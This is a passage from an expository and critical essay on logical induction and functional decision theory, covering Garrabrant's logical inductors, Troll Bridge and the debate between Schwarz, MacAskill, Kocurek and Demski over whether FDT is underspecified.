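The last step requires suitable prices to exist. Suitable prices can be found by an adjustment that raises the price of each sentence the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of each one it wants to sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. Because the firm's orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of prices that this adjustment leaves unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only what costs $1 and sells only what costs nothing, so it can't profit. The algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices close enough to these.

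When there is only one sentence to price, the method finds a compromise price between the traders. Suppose that one trader orders 3 × (0.8 − p) shares at price p and another orders 0.4 − p, where a negative number means selling. At 70 cents, the first buys 0.3 of a share and the second sells 0.3, so their combined order is zero. The price is closer to 80 cents than to 40 because the first trader's order changes three times as much for a given change in price.

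Continuity matters most for sentences about the market itself. One example is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any other, no price would balance their orders. Continuous traders reduce their orders as the price approaches 50 cents, so a stable price exists. Over successive days, the prices of such sentences converge to 50 cents, and no efficient trader can tell which side of 50 cents the price will fall on. An agent that reasons about its own choices needs to handle such sentences.

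### The price of one digit of π

For each n, let sentence n be the claim that a certain digit of π is a 7, with the positions growing so fast that nobody can calculate the digit by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues use the Ackermann function to choose the positions. The price of sentence n on day n converges to 10 cents as n increases, provided that the digits look random to the market's traders, meaning that no efficient rule, even one that uses the prices, can pick out a group of these sentences in which the long-run share of 7s differs from one in ten.

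If the price instead fell below 9 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy on those days, keeping its unsettled holdings to at most one share in total. About a tenth of its shares would eventually pay $1, so it would gain a cent or more per share on average and exploit the market. If the price kept going above 11 cents, a trader could exploit the market by selling shares.

The price of each of these sentences eventually goes to $0 or $1, once the list of theorems settles the digit. Before then, the price must fit with the prices of related sentences. Exactly one of the ten possible digits is correct, so the sum of their day-n prices converges to $1 as n grows, even though nobody has yet ruled out any of them.

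The earlier paper *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015) set a similar test for a single sequence of sentences about the first digits of enormous numbers. Benford's law, a pattern observed in many collections of numbers, gives the first digit about a 30% chance of being a 1. Logical inductors must pass every such test that an efficient trader could make money from.

The criterion still doesn't determine the price of a statement about one digit on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. A logical inductor would therefore remain one even if someone set every price on day 23 to zero, including the price of "1 + 1 = 2". The criterion fails the standard of explicit definition for any single question, because that standard requires two competent readers to get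 the same number. The algorithm does give a definite price, but that price depends on the order in which the programmer lists the traders and the candidate prices.

### Learning faster than the proofs arrive

Logical inductors also learn to recognize theorems before anyone proves them. Suppose that an efficient program can write out a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, however long their proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem of provability induction is that

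Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n → ∞.

For example, suppose a very slow program always returns 0, 1 or 2, but PA can't prove this in general. For each input n, PA can prove it by running the program to the end, which might take until day 2ⁿ. A logical inductor still comes to price "the program returns 0, 1 or 2 on input n" near $1 by day n. If it didn't, a trader could buy a share at a discount, wait for the proof, collect the dollar and repeat. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough earlier ones.

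The price of every sentence also provably converges, since a trader could profit forever from a price that kept swinging between two levels. The limits obey the laws of probability and give every theorem a price of $1. This does not contradict Mercier and colleagues' result, because a program can compute each day's prices but not their limits.

There is also no program that can calculate, for every theorem and every margin of error, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. Someone could use such a program to decide which sentences are theorems of PA, which no algorithm can do. To test a sentence, they would list PA's theorems one by one while checking the sentence's price against the calculated days. A theorem would eventually appear on the list. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of a sentence PA can't prove has a limit below $1, so that price would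 eventually be outside some margin after the day calculated for it.

Mercier and colleagues' objection therefore applies here. They accept that statisticians also rely on long-run results, but point out that those results come with rates of convergence, which a scientist can use to judge when a sample is large enough. Provability induction is more informative than convergence alone, since it concerns the price of the nth sentence on the nth day, but it comes with no such rate, so nobody can say for which n the prices start to be good.

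Logical inductors also violate Gaifman's 1964 principle that someone who has seen every instance of a general claim hold should become certain of the claim. Mercier and colleagues show that this principle, together with certainty about theorems, would give every truth of arithmetic probability 1 and every falsehood probability 0. A logical inductor comes to assign high probability to the claim that any particular search for a contradiction in PA will fail. But PA can't prove its own consistency, so the probability of "PA is consistent" never converges to 1.

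### A Dutch book with a time limit

The logical induction criterion weakens the standard used in a classical argument for the laws of probability. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain will pay 60 cents for a bet on each that pays $1 if it wins. She spends $1.20 and gets back exactly $1, so she is certain to lose 20 cents. Ramsey and de Finetti argued that credences are rational only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

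This standard assumes logical omniscience. A bookmaker who has calculated that the digit of π is a 7 can buy a bet on it for 10 cents from someone who hasn't, and is certain to collect a dollar. Hacking and the philosopher Ellery Eells therefore called for a weaker requirement. In Garrabrant and colleagues' version, the bookmaker must be an efficient program and must make unlimited gains from a limited risk, so a single sure loss is no longer a sign of irrationality.

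"Logical Induction" defends its criterion partly by showing how much follows from it. The paper lists 17 features that people wanted in a theory of uncertainty about mathematics. The algorithm was designed to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and ten others followed, including calibration, sensible conditional probabilities and trust in one's own future beliefs. This is good evidence that the definition is not arbitrary, but a derivation like Savage's provides a different kind of support because it starts from principles that are supposed to be compelling in themselves.

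Garrabrant and colleagues use traders that run in polynomial time, partly for convenience, because this class is mathematically well behaved. They note that a narrower class would give an inductor that needs less computation but is "dumber". The algorithm must do far more computing than any of the traders it guards against, so a reasoner with only a trader's resources can't use it to decide what to believe.

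### Choosing by price

A decision rule is easy to add to Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, though they do not offer the algorithm as a way to make decisions. Suppose each day an agent faces a version of Newcomb's problem written as a program. The agent can use the market's probabilities for sentences such as "I take one box today" to choose the act with the highest expected payoff conditional on performing it.

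| Sentence about today | Price | Price given the act |
|---|---|---|
| I take one box | $0.80 | |
| I take one box, and the opaque box is full | $0.792 | 0.99 |
| I take both boxes | $0.20 | |
| I take both boxes, and the opaque box is full | $0.002 | 0.01 |

One-boxing is then worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so the agent takes one box. This is evidential decision theory with market prices as credences. Market prices don't reveal in advance what the agent's program will return, so the agent can be uncertain about its own act without anyone adding that uncertainty by hand.

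The rule fails when the agent stops performing an act. Suppose that each day it can take $5 or a closed box. A long calculation determines what is in the box, and the answer is always $10, but the list of theorems confirms this only much later. On some day the prices might be these:

| Sentence about today | Price |
|---|---|
| The box contains $10 | $0.9991 |
| I take the box | $0.0010 |
| I take the box, and it contains $10 | $0.0001 |
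| I take the box, and it contains nothing | $0.0009 |

The market assigns a price of almost 1 to the statement that the box contains $10. But the price of that statement conditional on the agent taking the box is only 0.0001/0.001, or 0.1. Taking the box therefore seems to be worth $1, so the agent takes the $5 and leaves the box closed.

A trader who sees the error can sell shares in "I take the box, and it contains nothing", but each share sells for less than $0.001 and exposes the trader to a possible loss of $1 until the list settles the matter. If the three small prices halve every day, selling one share a day brings in less than $0.002 in total. The error can therefore last forever without anyone exploiting the market. The ratio the agent relies on does not converge to the correct value, even though all four prices do.

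The first obstacle in Scott Garrabrant's 2017 post, *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, is that an agent never observes the results of acts it doesn't take. The five-and-ten problem raised the same difficulty for proof-based agents.

The usual remedy is exploration, which means making the agent try each act now and then at unpredictable times. This works in the example with the closed box. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on what the predictor can foresee. Suppose an agent usually takes one box, and the predictor foresees this habit but not the rare days of exploration. The opaque box is then full on those days too, so the agent finds that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, and it switches. The predictor soon forecasts the new habit and leaves the opaque box empty. Two-boxing now pays $1,000, and exploratory one-boxing pays nothing. The agent has learned to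 two-box, as causal decision theory recommends, although it calculates as an evidential decision theorist would. If the predictor also foresaw the exploration, the agent would learn to one-box.

Garrabrant's second obstacle concerns updatelessness. Suppose a predictor looks at a distant digit of π. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is even, the predictor pays $10,000 to an agent that would have handed over the $100. Before anyone calculates the digit, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. An agent that uses its current probabilities will refuse to pay once it learns that the digit is odd. To follow updateless decision theory, it would have to use its probabilities from before it knew the digit, but those would also leave out everything else it has worked out since. Nobody has a general rule for how far back it should go.

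### Troll Bridge

Exploration doesn't help if someone punishes it. Demski's 2019 post *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes an agent that would like to cross a bridge. Say that crossing safely is worth 10 to the agent and staying put is worth 0. If the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, a troll will blow up the bridge and the agent will get −10. PA is consistent, so the agent should cross.

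A simple proof-based agent crosses if PA proves that crossing yields 10, and otherwise stays. In fact it stays, for the same reason that an earlier proof-based agent took a guaranteed 5 over an act that yielded 10 if PA was consistent. It would cross only if PA were inconsistent, so PA proves that if the agent crosses, it gets −10.

An agent that chooses by conditional prices can run into the same problem. Suppose it had a proof that crossing yields −10 and crossed anyway. Its prices must then be wrong, and if they are designed to agree with every proof, that could happen only if PA were inconsistent, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge. So if there is a proof that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. If PA can verify this reasoning, PA proves that crossing yields −10, by Löb's theorem. A troll could also blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses only to explore,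 so that all the agent's evidence about crossing would come from explosions.

A causal decision theorist would say that crossing a bridge has no influence on whether PA is consistent, so the agent should hold PA's consistency fixed and cross. On this view, the agent errs by treating its act as evidence about something it can't affect, and it takes one box in Newcomb's problem for the same reason. Agent-foundations researchers generally want an agent that both one-boxes and crosses. They therefore need a principle by which an agent's choice bears on the output of a predictor's program but not on the consistency of PA, although both are mathematical facts. The logical induction criterion doesn't provide one. Garrabrant and colleagues say they have no guarantee that conditional prices are reasonable when the condition is provably false, as it is for any act that the agent's program provably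 doesn't return.

### Agents that test promises

Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer avoid conditional prices altogether in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, published in 2023. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time it picks an option, estimates the reward, and then sees the reward for that option only. A hypothesis is an efficient program that recommends an option and promises a certain reward. A rational agent must meet two conditions, roughly as follows:

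- Its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimates, the agent must test it again and again by following its recommendation. It may reject the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises.

In the earlier choice between $5 and a closed box, an agent that always takes the $5 and correctly expects $5 violates the second condition, because the hypothesis "take the box and get $10" predicts a higher payoff and the agent has never tested it. When the agent takes the box, it finds $10. The definition thus makes exploration part of rationality, whereas the previous agent needed a separate rule for it. The theory also drops the assumption of logical omniscience. For instance, the agent learns to value at about 10 cents a bet that pays $1 if a distant digit of π is 7.

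This is an advance for repeated choices, because the agent never needs to answer "what would have happened today if I had chosen differently?" For the same reason, it gives little help with one-time choices, and Newcomb's problem is usually one of these. In a repeated version where the predictor is right 99% of the time about every choice, including tests, the results support the hypothesis that taking one box yields $990,000 on average and count against any hypothesis that predicts more for taking both. If the predictor foresees only the agent's habits but not its tests, two-boxing again looks better whenever the agent tests it.

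To get an answer to Newcomb's problem from a logical inductor, someone has to supply:

- a program for the world, including whether the predictor foresees the agent's exploration, which can decide the answer;
- a rule for turning prices into choices, such as conditioning on each act, and a schedule of exploration;
- a long series of similar problems, since the guarantees concern only the long run;
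- a list of theorems, a class of traders and an order in which to consider them, because the criterion alone sets no price on any given day.

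## The philosophers' charge that functional decision theory is underspecified

Philosophers who call functional decision theory (FDT) underspecified mostly mean that nobody has explained how to work out which mathematical facts depend on an agent's choice. FDT takes these dependencies as an input, like the payoffs. An agent has to know them to take one box in Newcomb's problem and still cross the bridge in the Troll Bridge problem, and the logical induction criterion doesn't determine them.

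### The rule and its graph

Yudkowsky and Soares define the theory by the rule

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a with the highest value of E(V | do(F = a)).

P is the agent's probability distribution, G is a graph of what depends on what, x is what she has observed, and E(V) is the expected utility of the outcome. F is a variable in the graph that stands for the output of FDT when it runs on P, G and x. The "do" operator is Pearl's. Pearl's version of causal decision theory (CDT) has the same form, but it sets the variable for the agent's physical act instead of F.

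In FDT's graph, an arrow can represent logical or mathematical dependence as well as causal influence. For the two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, the graph might contain a variable for the sum, with an arrow to each display. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between such calculators subjunctive dependence.

The rule mentions its own output, but this is not viciously circular, because the agent can use a variable to name the output before she knows its value. Quining, which Slepnev's agent also used, provides the name.

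For Newcomb's problem, the graph is the earlier causal graph with F in place of the agent's disposition, so F has arrows to the act and to the forecast. CDT sets the act, which does not change the forecast, whereas FDT sets F, which changes both. The opaque box is full with probability 0.99 if F is set to one-boxing and 0.01 if F is set to two-boxing. The expected payoff is therefore $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

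An agent who has followed this reasoning will be 99% sure that the box is full, so she might seem to have a reason to take the other box as well. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that when she supposes that she takes both boxes, she sets F to two-boxing, and on that supposition the box is probably empty.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) gives the same two figures, but it differs from FDT when a correlation has another source. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. A simple evidential theorist would refrain from smoking because it is evidence of the lesion, and so of cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the lesion doesn't depend on the agent's decision function, so their graph has no arrow from F to the lesion, and FDT recommends smoking. FDT treats the predictor differently only because the graph has an arrow from F to the predictor,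 and someone has to decide whether to draw such an arrow in each case.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares leave open

Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked a rule that needs no graph. They write one with an operator called "true", which takes any sentence and returns the agent's probabilities for a scenario in which that sentence holds. They say they don't know how to define the operator and use the graph instead.

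FDT's output on a given input is a mathematical fact. If FDT in fact outputs one-boxing, then "FDT outputs two-boxing" is false in the same way as "6288 + 1048 = 7337". A conditional that begins with such a falsehood is a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of counterpossibles. They also describe working out the graph from observation and experiment as "perhaps the largest open problem" for the theory. Pearl has methods for discovering causal arrows, but nobody has comparable methods for the non-causal ones.

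They consider one way around the problem, in which the agent could ask what would happen if she used a different decision function. That is a possible state of affairs, but the predictor forecasts the output of the function she actually uses. To make the forecast match her choice, she would have to imagine the predictor treating her actual function as though it behaved like the other one, which brings back the original difficulty.

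Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about both sides of an unsettled conjecture, even though one side is impossible, and people are fairly good at noticing when someone is predicting them. The comparison with mathematicians fits an agent who hasn't worked out what she will do, but it fits less well once she is nearly certain that FDT outputs one-boxing, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect her to be. Mathematicians who have proved a conjecture seldom need to know what would follow if it were false.

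Later work mostly takes the missing part as given. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, add that a full specification needs a notion of similarity between algorithms. They leave both to future work because they think FDT's recommendations are clear in the cases they discuss. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) simplifies the theory by treating the decision function as the only cause of an act, and specifies by hand which other variables depend on that function.

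### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

Schwarz doesn't think functional decision theory's recommendations are clear. In the referee report he published in 2018, he complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain how to calculate probabilities on an impossible supposition, and says he knows of no good model for doing so.

Mathematicians suppose falsehoods when they argue by contradiction. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. They accept whatever follows from the supposition, but every statement follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT's suppositions worked this way, supposing that FDT recommended two-boxing would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars.

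An agent could avoid this by not drawing every consequence of what she supposes. Schwarz argues that the agent's probabilities would then be incoherent. While she supposes that FDT outputs two-boxing, she presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic. But arithmetic entails that FDT outputs one-boxing, so she would have to give probability 1 both to FDT outputting one-boxing and to FDT outputting two-boxing.

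Schwarz also asks how far the supposition extends, since it concerns a function and not an event at a particular time and place. Assume that FDT takes one box whether the clear box holds $1,000 or $1,001. If we suppose that it takes both boxes in the $1,000 problem, does it still take one in the $1,001 problem? If not, an agent might choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in the other.

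Demski has a partial answer to the worry about coherence. Logical inductors have many of the virtues of probability functions without being certain of everything that follows from what is already known. But Demski accepts that researchers have so far obtained only evidential conditionals from them. As in the example with $5 and a closed box, these conditionals can be badly wrong about acts the agent rarely performs.

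Kocurek, a causal decision theorist, questions whether FDT needs impossible suppositions at all. If the winning lottery number is 7, the winning number could still have been even, although 7 could not. "My decision algorithm" can likewise refer, in each possible world, to whatever algorithm the agent uses there. Supposing that her algorithm outputs two-boxing then means supposing that she uses a different algorithm, which is possible. Schwarz had similarly suggested that the agent suppose she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act in the present problem.

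The supposition remains impossible only if the agent is certain that she would use the same function no matter what it output, a condition Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. Few people meet this condition, since they don't know which function describes their decisions. A program with access to its own source code might meet it, and such programs were the original reason for developing FDT.

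Kocurek thinks this reading arguably preserves the answers that FDT's supporters want, but it requires further choices, including when the agent's algorithm became different in the counterfactual case. If the algorithm changed a moment before her choice, the predictor examined the old one and the forecast stays the same. To get one-boxing, the theorist has to specify that the algorithm was already different when the predictor examined it.

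The reading can also change what the theory recommends. In an example of Schwarz's, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he still values existing. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If he supposes that FDT itself recommends against children, he would probably never have existed, so he should have them. If he supposes only that *his own* algorithm recommends against children, his father could still have chosen to have them, so he has no such reason. Schwarz uses the case as an objection to FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares formulate it. A supporter of Kocurek's reading would see it as a case where two versions of FDT disagree.

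For agents who do know their own function, Kocurek offers a different reply. An agent who reasons in a nonstandard logic may accept both a sentence and what she calls its negation, but the theorist who describes her can still obey the laws of probability. The theorist's "not" and the agent's "not" are different operations, so the theorist can apply the usual laws to the first and use the second to describe how the agent thinks. On this view, an agent who supposes something impossible considers other interpretations of her words and checks what is true under those that make the supposition true.

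This answers the charge of incoherence. Kocurek also lists several existing theories of counterpossibles, some using impossible worlds and some using graphs that contain necessary facts, so there are more models of counterpossibles than Schwarz's report suggests. But he grants that his own proposal is incomplete, because context has to determine which reinterpretations are reasonable. An agent in Newcomb's problem needs to know whether the forecast changes when she supposes a different output. Some reinterpretations change it and others don't, and the laws of probability permit both.

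Kocurek suggests that artificial agents could use ordinary machine learning to learn which graphs yield the most utility in typical situations. An engineer could try this, but it would replace a definition with a training process, and the engineer would first have to decide how to measure the utility a graph yields.

### Whether Joyce's theorem carries over

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that Joyce's representation theorem, which covers both EDT and CDT, also applies to FDT. Joyce left open how an agent's suppositions should work, and they say that FDT differs from CDT only in how it specifies this.

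Schwarz replies that FDT violates two conditions stated in the theorem. Joyce requires that, on each supposition, an agent's probabilities remain coherent and whatever she supposes become certain. Schwarz has already argued that impossible suppositions violate the first, and he thinks that blackmail cases violate the second more obviously.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, a blackmailer has a program that sends the agent a letter and then publishes a secret, costing her $1,000,000, unless she pays $1,000. The blackmailer runs the program only after predicting that she will pay. Suppose this prediction is wrong for 0.09% of the people who would refuse. If FDT's output on receiving the letter is "refuse", the agent gets a letter with probability 0.0009, for an expected loss of $900. If the output is "pay", she always gets a letter and loses $1,000. Under FDT, she should therefore refuse,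 even after the letter has arrived.

If we suppose that FDT outputs "refuse", however, the probability that the agent actually refuses a blackmailer is only 0.0009, because she will almost certainly never hear from one. Joyce's condition requires that probability to be 1. Schwarz concludes that an FDT agent can't be supposing the act, and that Yudkowsky and Soares should drop their claims about what would happen if she performed it.

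A defender of FDT can meet both conditions by having the agent suppose "F = refuse" instead. That supposition is certain by construction, even if no letter arrives. The probabilities remain coherent within the graph because it treats F as an ordinary variable with several possible values. But the defender has to omit from the model the arithmetic that determines F. That is a reasonable simplification for a small problem, but it avoids the impossible supposition without explaining it.

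Even if the theorem applies, it does little to answer the charge, because Joyce's conditions permit both the causal and the evidential theorist's probabilities in Newcomb's problem. The theorem can show that an FDT agent should maximize expected utility relative to her suppositions, but not whether the forecast varies with F. Schwarz does not think a new theory needs a representation theorem, and he objects mainly because Yudkowsky and Soares said they had one.

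### When two processes run the same algorithm

The philosopher William MacAskill made a different argument for indeterminacy in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign has its usual meaning in the foreign country, the two calculators run different algorithms, but if it means "positive" there, they run the same algorithm in different notation.

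MacAskill thinks there is no fact about which algorithm a physical process runs beyond how someone interprets its inputs and outputs, and that this interpretation is arbitrary. If so, whether the predictor runs the agent's algorithm also depends on the interpretation, and FDT would recommend taking one box under one interpretation and both boxes under another.

Philosophers have tried to define when a physical process carries out a computation, usually by mapping the process's states to those of the computation. MacAskill objects that a process usually has many such mappings, so it would count as running many algorithms at once. If some part of the US economy happened to match FDT's algorithm under one mapping, the agent would have to imagine the economy changing along with her choice.

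Most ways of predicting someone also involve nothing like running her algorithm. A predictor might only ask where the agent comes from, for example, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. On the most natural reading, FDT treats the link between origin and choice as a mere correlation and recommends two-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor to represent the agent with notes on scratch paper, but they don't explain when a note is detailed enough to count as a representation. MacAskill concludes that FDT is "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note".

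In a detailed reply to MacAskill, Demski thinks the dependence in the nationality case might be partial. Suppose a Scot two-boxes because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scottish children read. If she took one box instead, the tale's other readers might too, though this may not be enough to change the forecast. Demski accepts two-boxing in some cases of this kind and treats the hard ones as requirements that a future account of counterpossibles should meet. This is a sensible way to run a research program, but it means admitting that no existing account gives the answer.

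MacAskill also describes a series of cases that begins with a brute physical process and ends with a sophisticated predictor. Somewhere in the series FDT must switch from two-boxing to one-boxing, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much. Demski answers that every expected utility theory has sharp switches, since a tiny change can reverse the recommendation when one act is worth 1 and another 0.999. This answers the complaint about sharpness, but nobody can yet calculate where FDT switches in MacAskill's series, whereas anyone with the probabilities and utilities can calculate where an ordinary switch occurs.

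Demski thinks that questions about consciousness and suffering depend on which computations are taking place, and so would also like there to be a fact about this. If they do, philosophers who hold that minds are computations have the same problem and a reason to work on it, but FDT would still lack the definition it needs.

### The exchange of 2026

A blogger renewed the attack on FDT at the end of June 2026, again asking when two algorithms are the same. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, posted on July 3, concedes that the critics are right about the theory as stated. It proposes a replacement theory that looks for isomorphisms (relabelings of inputs and outputs that turn one function into another) instead of determining whether two algorithms are the same.

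MacAskill's calculators are isomorphic because adding or removing the minus sign converts either one's output into the other's. Checking this doesn't require knowing what the sign means. A relabeling like this may also cover only part of what two processes do. For example, two negotiators might match only in how they respond to a low offer.

The agent decides in four steps:

1. She works out what CDT recommends and its expected utility, which serves as a baseline.
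2. She looks for probable isomorphisms between her own decision process and parts of the world.
3. For each one, she finds the plan that does best if the matching process follows it too, weighted by the probability that the isomorphism is real. If it isn't real, she assumes that the world behaves as CDT says.
4. If the best plan beats the baseline, she adopts it. Otherwise she does what CDT recommends.

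An isomorphism with the US economy matters only if the agent can find it and see how her choices would change her utility through it, and nobody has described such an isomorphism. If the predictor looks at a gene, no relabeling connects the gene to her choice, so she takes both boxes. The post recommends identifying isomorphisms by ordinary methods, such as comparing code, searching for inputs on which two programs differ, and testing a predictor in randomized trials.

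This is a real advance on the question of the calculators, but the four steps don't reliably produce one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that the predictor runs a perfect simulation and the agent is certain of it. The plan to one-box is then worth $1,000,000. The baseline is two-boxing, which CDT values at $1,000,000x + $1,000, where x is the agent's credence that the opaque box is full. The plan is worth more than the baseline if x is below 0.999. But an agent who expects to take one box is certain that the opaque box is full, so the baseline is worth $1,001,000, and by step 4 she takes both boxes. If she then expects to take both, x drops to 0 and she switches back to one-boxing.

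She could avoid this by assuming that the simulation copies her when she evaluates two-boxing, as she does for one-boxing. Two-boxing would then be worth only $1,000. This repair is easy, but it changes the rule, because she would no longer compare the plan's value with the expected value under CDT.

The post also accepts that agents who differ in their ability to find isomorphisms will "legitimately decide differently". That seems right for a decision procedure, since the result of any procedure depends on its user's abilities. Philosophers who want a criterion of rightness will still ask whether an agent who overlooked an isomorphism chose the correct act.

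### What it means to do better

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that its followers get more utility. They restrict this claim to what they call fair problems, because anyone can invent a problem that punishes the followers of a particular theory. In a fair problem, the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behavior in that problem. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor rewards people who predictably take one box, however they reached that decision.

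Yudkowsky and Soares admit they can't define fairness precisely. Suppose someone owns a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on the act, yet the FDT agent always loses, while agents who follow other theories might win. Yudkowsky and Soares feel that the other agents should instead face copies of themselves, but they don't know how to change such problems this way in general. The theorem about modal UDT uses a similar but precisely defined condition, extensionality. The "evil" problems meet this condition, so it doesn't exclude the case of the copy.

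Schwarz points out that "depends only on her behavior" is ambiguous. If the dependence is evidential, EDT will often do best. If it is causal, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff also depends on the opaque box's contents, which the agent doesn't control. FDT does best when the phrase is interpreted in a way tailored to FDT.

The result also depends on which agents we compare. Suppose a CDT agent and an FDT agent each see a million dollars in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The CDT agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000 more than the FDT agent, but FDT agents see the million far more often. Schwarz thinks the better test is how well a theory does across many decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them, but he says he can't prove this to someone who disagrees.

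MacAskill finds that Yudkowsky and Soares's paper measures a decision theory's success in several ways: by how much its followers get out of life, by their average results when they face a dilemma repeatedly, by expected utility (without saying when the agent calculates it), and by results in situations that the agent isn't actually in. The most common measure ranks procedures for a whole life, whereas EDT and CDT are criteria for judging single acts. MacAskill adds, as Schwarz does, that the best procedure depends on how the world treats those who follow it, and that people usually do better with rules of thumb than with any of these theories.

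MacAskill would instead apply CDT separately to acts, characters and rules. Defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma could then be the right act, even if the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates.

Demski accepts that the paper "dropped the ball" on fairness and offers a more exact measure, expected utility according to the prior, by which the policy of updateless decision theory (UDT) does best. MacAskill objects that the prior may be out of date. For example, someone who once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since learned that she prefers hummus should choose hummus. Demski replies that UDT also recommends hummus, because a policy can depend on what she learns, and "choose whichever I turn out to like" has a higher expected utility according to the prior than "choose avocado regardless".

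Demski's measure is exact for any problem that can be drawn as a one-player game tree. Each branching point is either a chance event or a decision, and the player must decide the same way at points she can't tell apart. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's simulation of the player is one decision point and her real choice is another. If she can't tell them apart, a single policy covers both. With a 1% chance that the predictor misreads the simulation, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

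The answer depends on treating the two points as indistinguishable, and whoever draws the tree decides that. This is another form of the question about the two calculators. A causal theorist would draw the forecast as a chance event, which would make the policy of two-boxing worth $1,000 more.

MacAskill's bomb case shows how much the measure depends on a story's details. An agent must either take the left box, which may hold a deadly bomb, or pay $100 to take the right box, which is empty. A predictor has simulated her and put a bomb in the left box only if the simulation chose the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times. The agent now learns from a note that the left box holds a bomb.

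MacAskill says that under FDT the agent should take the box with the bomb, which he considers absurd. A commenter on his post points out that he never specified what the simulation saw. If it saw a bomb on the left, a policy of choosing left anyway saves $100 almost every time. Judged by the prior, that policy is better unless burning to death is as bad as losing about $10²⁶. If the simulation saw an empty box on the left, it chose left regardless of what the agent does on seeing a bomb. The agent can then choose right without affecting the prediction, and UDT recommends doing so. This way of judging policies is exact only when the problem is fully specified, so Demski asks anyone who poses a problem to describe how agents come to face it.

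The measure isn't neutral either, since UDT scores highest on it by definition. Demski argues that the theories are still asymmetric, because in many of these problems an EDT or CDT agent who could choose a procedure for future use would choose FDT, while an FDT agent would keep FDT. This is a good argument about which procedure to install, but Schwarz and MacAskill can accept it and still judge single acts by CDT.

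### An umbrella term and an exact model

Demski's general answer is that FDT was never meant to be one exact theory. As Demski understands it, "functional decision theory" was an umbrella term for the family of theories developed around MIRI, and its vagueness was partly deliberate. Within that family, UDT is exact for game trees with one player, and modal UDT, which searches for proofs about each policy, is exact for any problem expressible in provability logic.

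Modal UDT answers one form of the charge. Schwarz suspected that anything would follow from supposing that an agent gives an output it doesn't actually give. Modal UDT is deterministic, so for all but one of its possible outputs, it is mathematically false that it gives that output. It can still compare them by searching from the best outcome down. A theory in this family therefore need not be nonsense or empty.

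But an exact theory of toy problems doesn't specify the general theory. Demski admits that calling modal UDT an example of FDT is awkward, because FDT is supposed to use graphs and modal UDT doesn't. The two can also differ about what happens in the same problem. Suppose the predictor fills the box only when it can prove in Peano arithmetic that the agent will take one box. An FDT theorist who draws the usual arrow from F to the forecast expects the agent to get the million, but the version of modal UDT discussed earlier takes one box and gets nothing. What FDT implies about this predictor therefore depends on which version of FDT is meant.

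Modal UDT also leaves the question about the calculators unanswered. The predictor in its world program counts as running the agent's algorithm because a programmer wrote a call to `agent()`, or wrote code that provably does the same thing. When the predictor is a person, someone must first decide which program describes her, and two competent programmers might choose different ones.

In the reply to MacAskill, Demski acknowledges that functional decision theory lacks an account of logical counterfactuals. Demski considers this problem so serious that it would seem damning if some other approach could avoid it, but doubts that any can. Causal decision theory also takes the structure of a problem as given.

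The charge therefore applies to the general theory but not to its calculations. Two readers who start with the same graph will get the same numbers from FDT, as they would from Pearl's version of CDT. FDT falls short of the standard of explicit definition when the graph is drawn, because Yudkowsky and Soares provide no test for whether it should contain an arrow from F to the forecast. The arrow looks natural in the usual story, where the predictor simulates the agent, which is probably why supporters think the theory's recommendation is clear. If the predictor works from nationality or rough notes, the recommendation depends on whether the person drawing the graph includes the arrow.

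To get an answer to Newcomb's problem from FDT, someone has to supply:

- a graph with an arrow from the output of the agent's decision function to the forecast, which decides the answer;
- a judgment that the predictor's method, whether a simulation, a set of notes or a question about nationality, depends on that function closely enough to justify the arrow;
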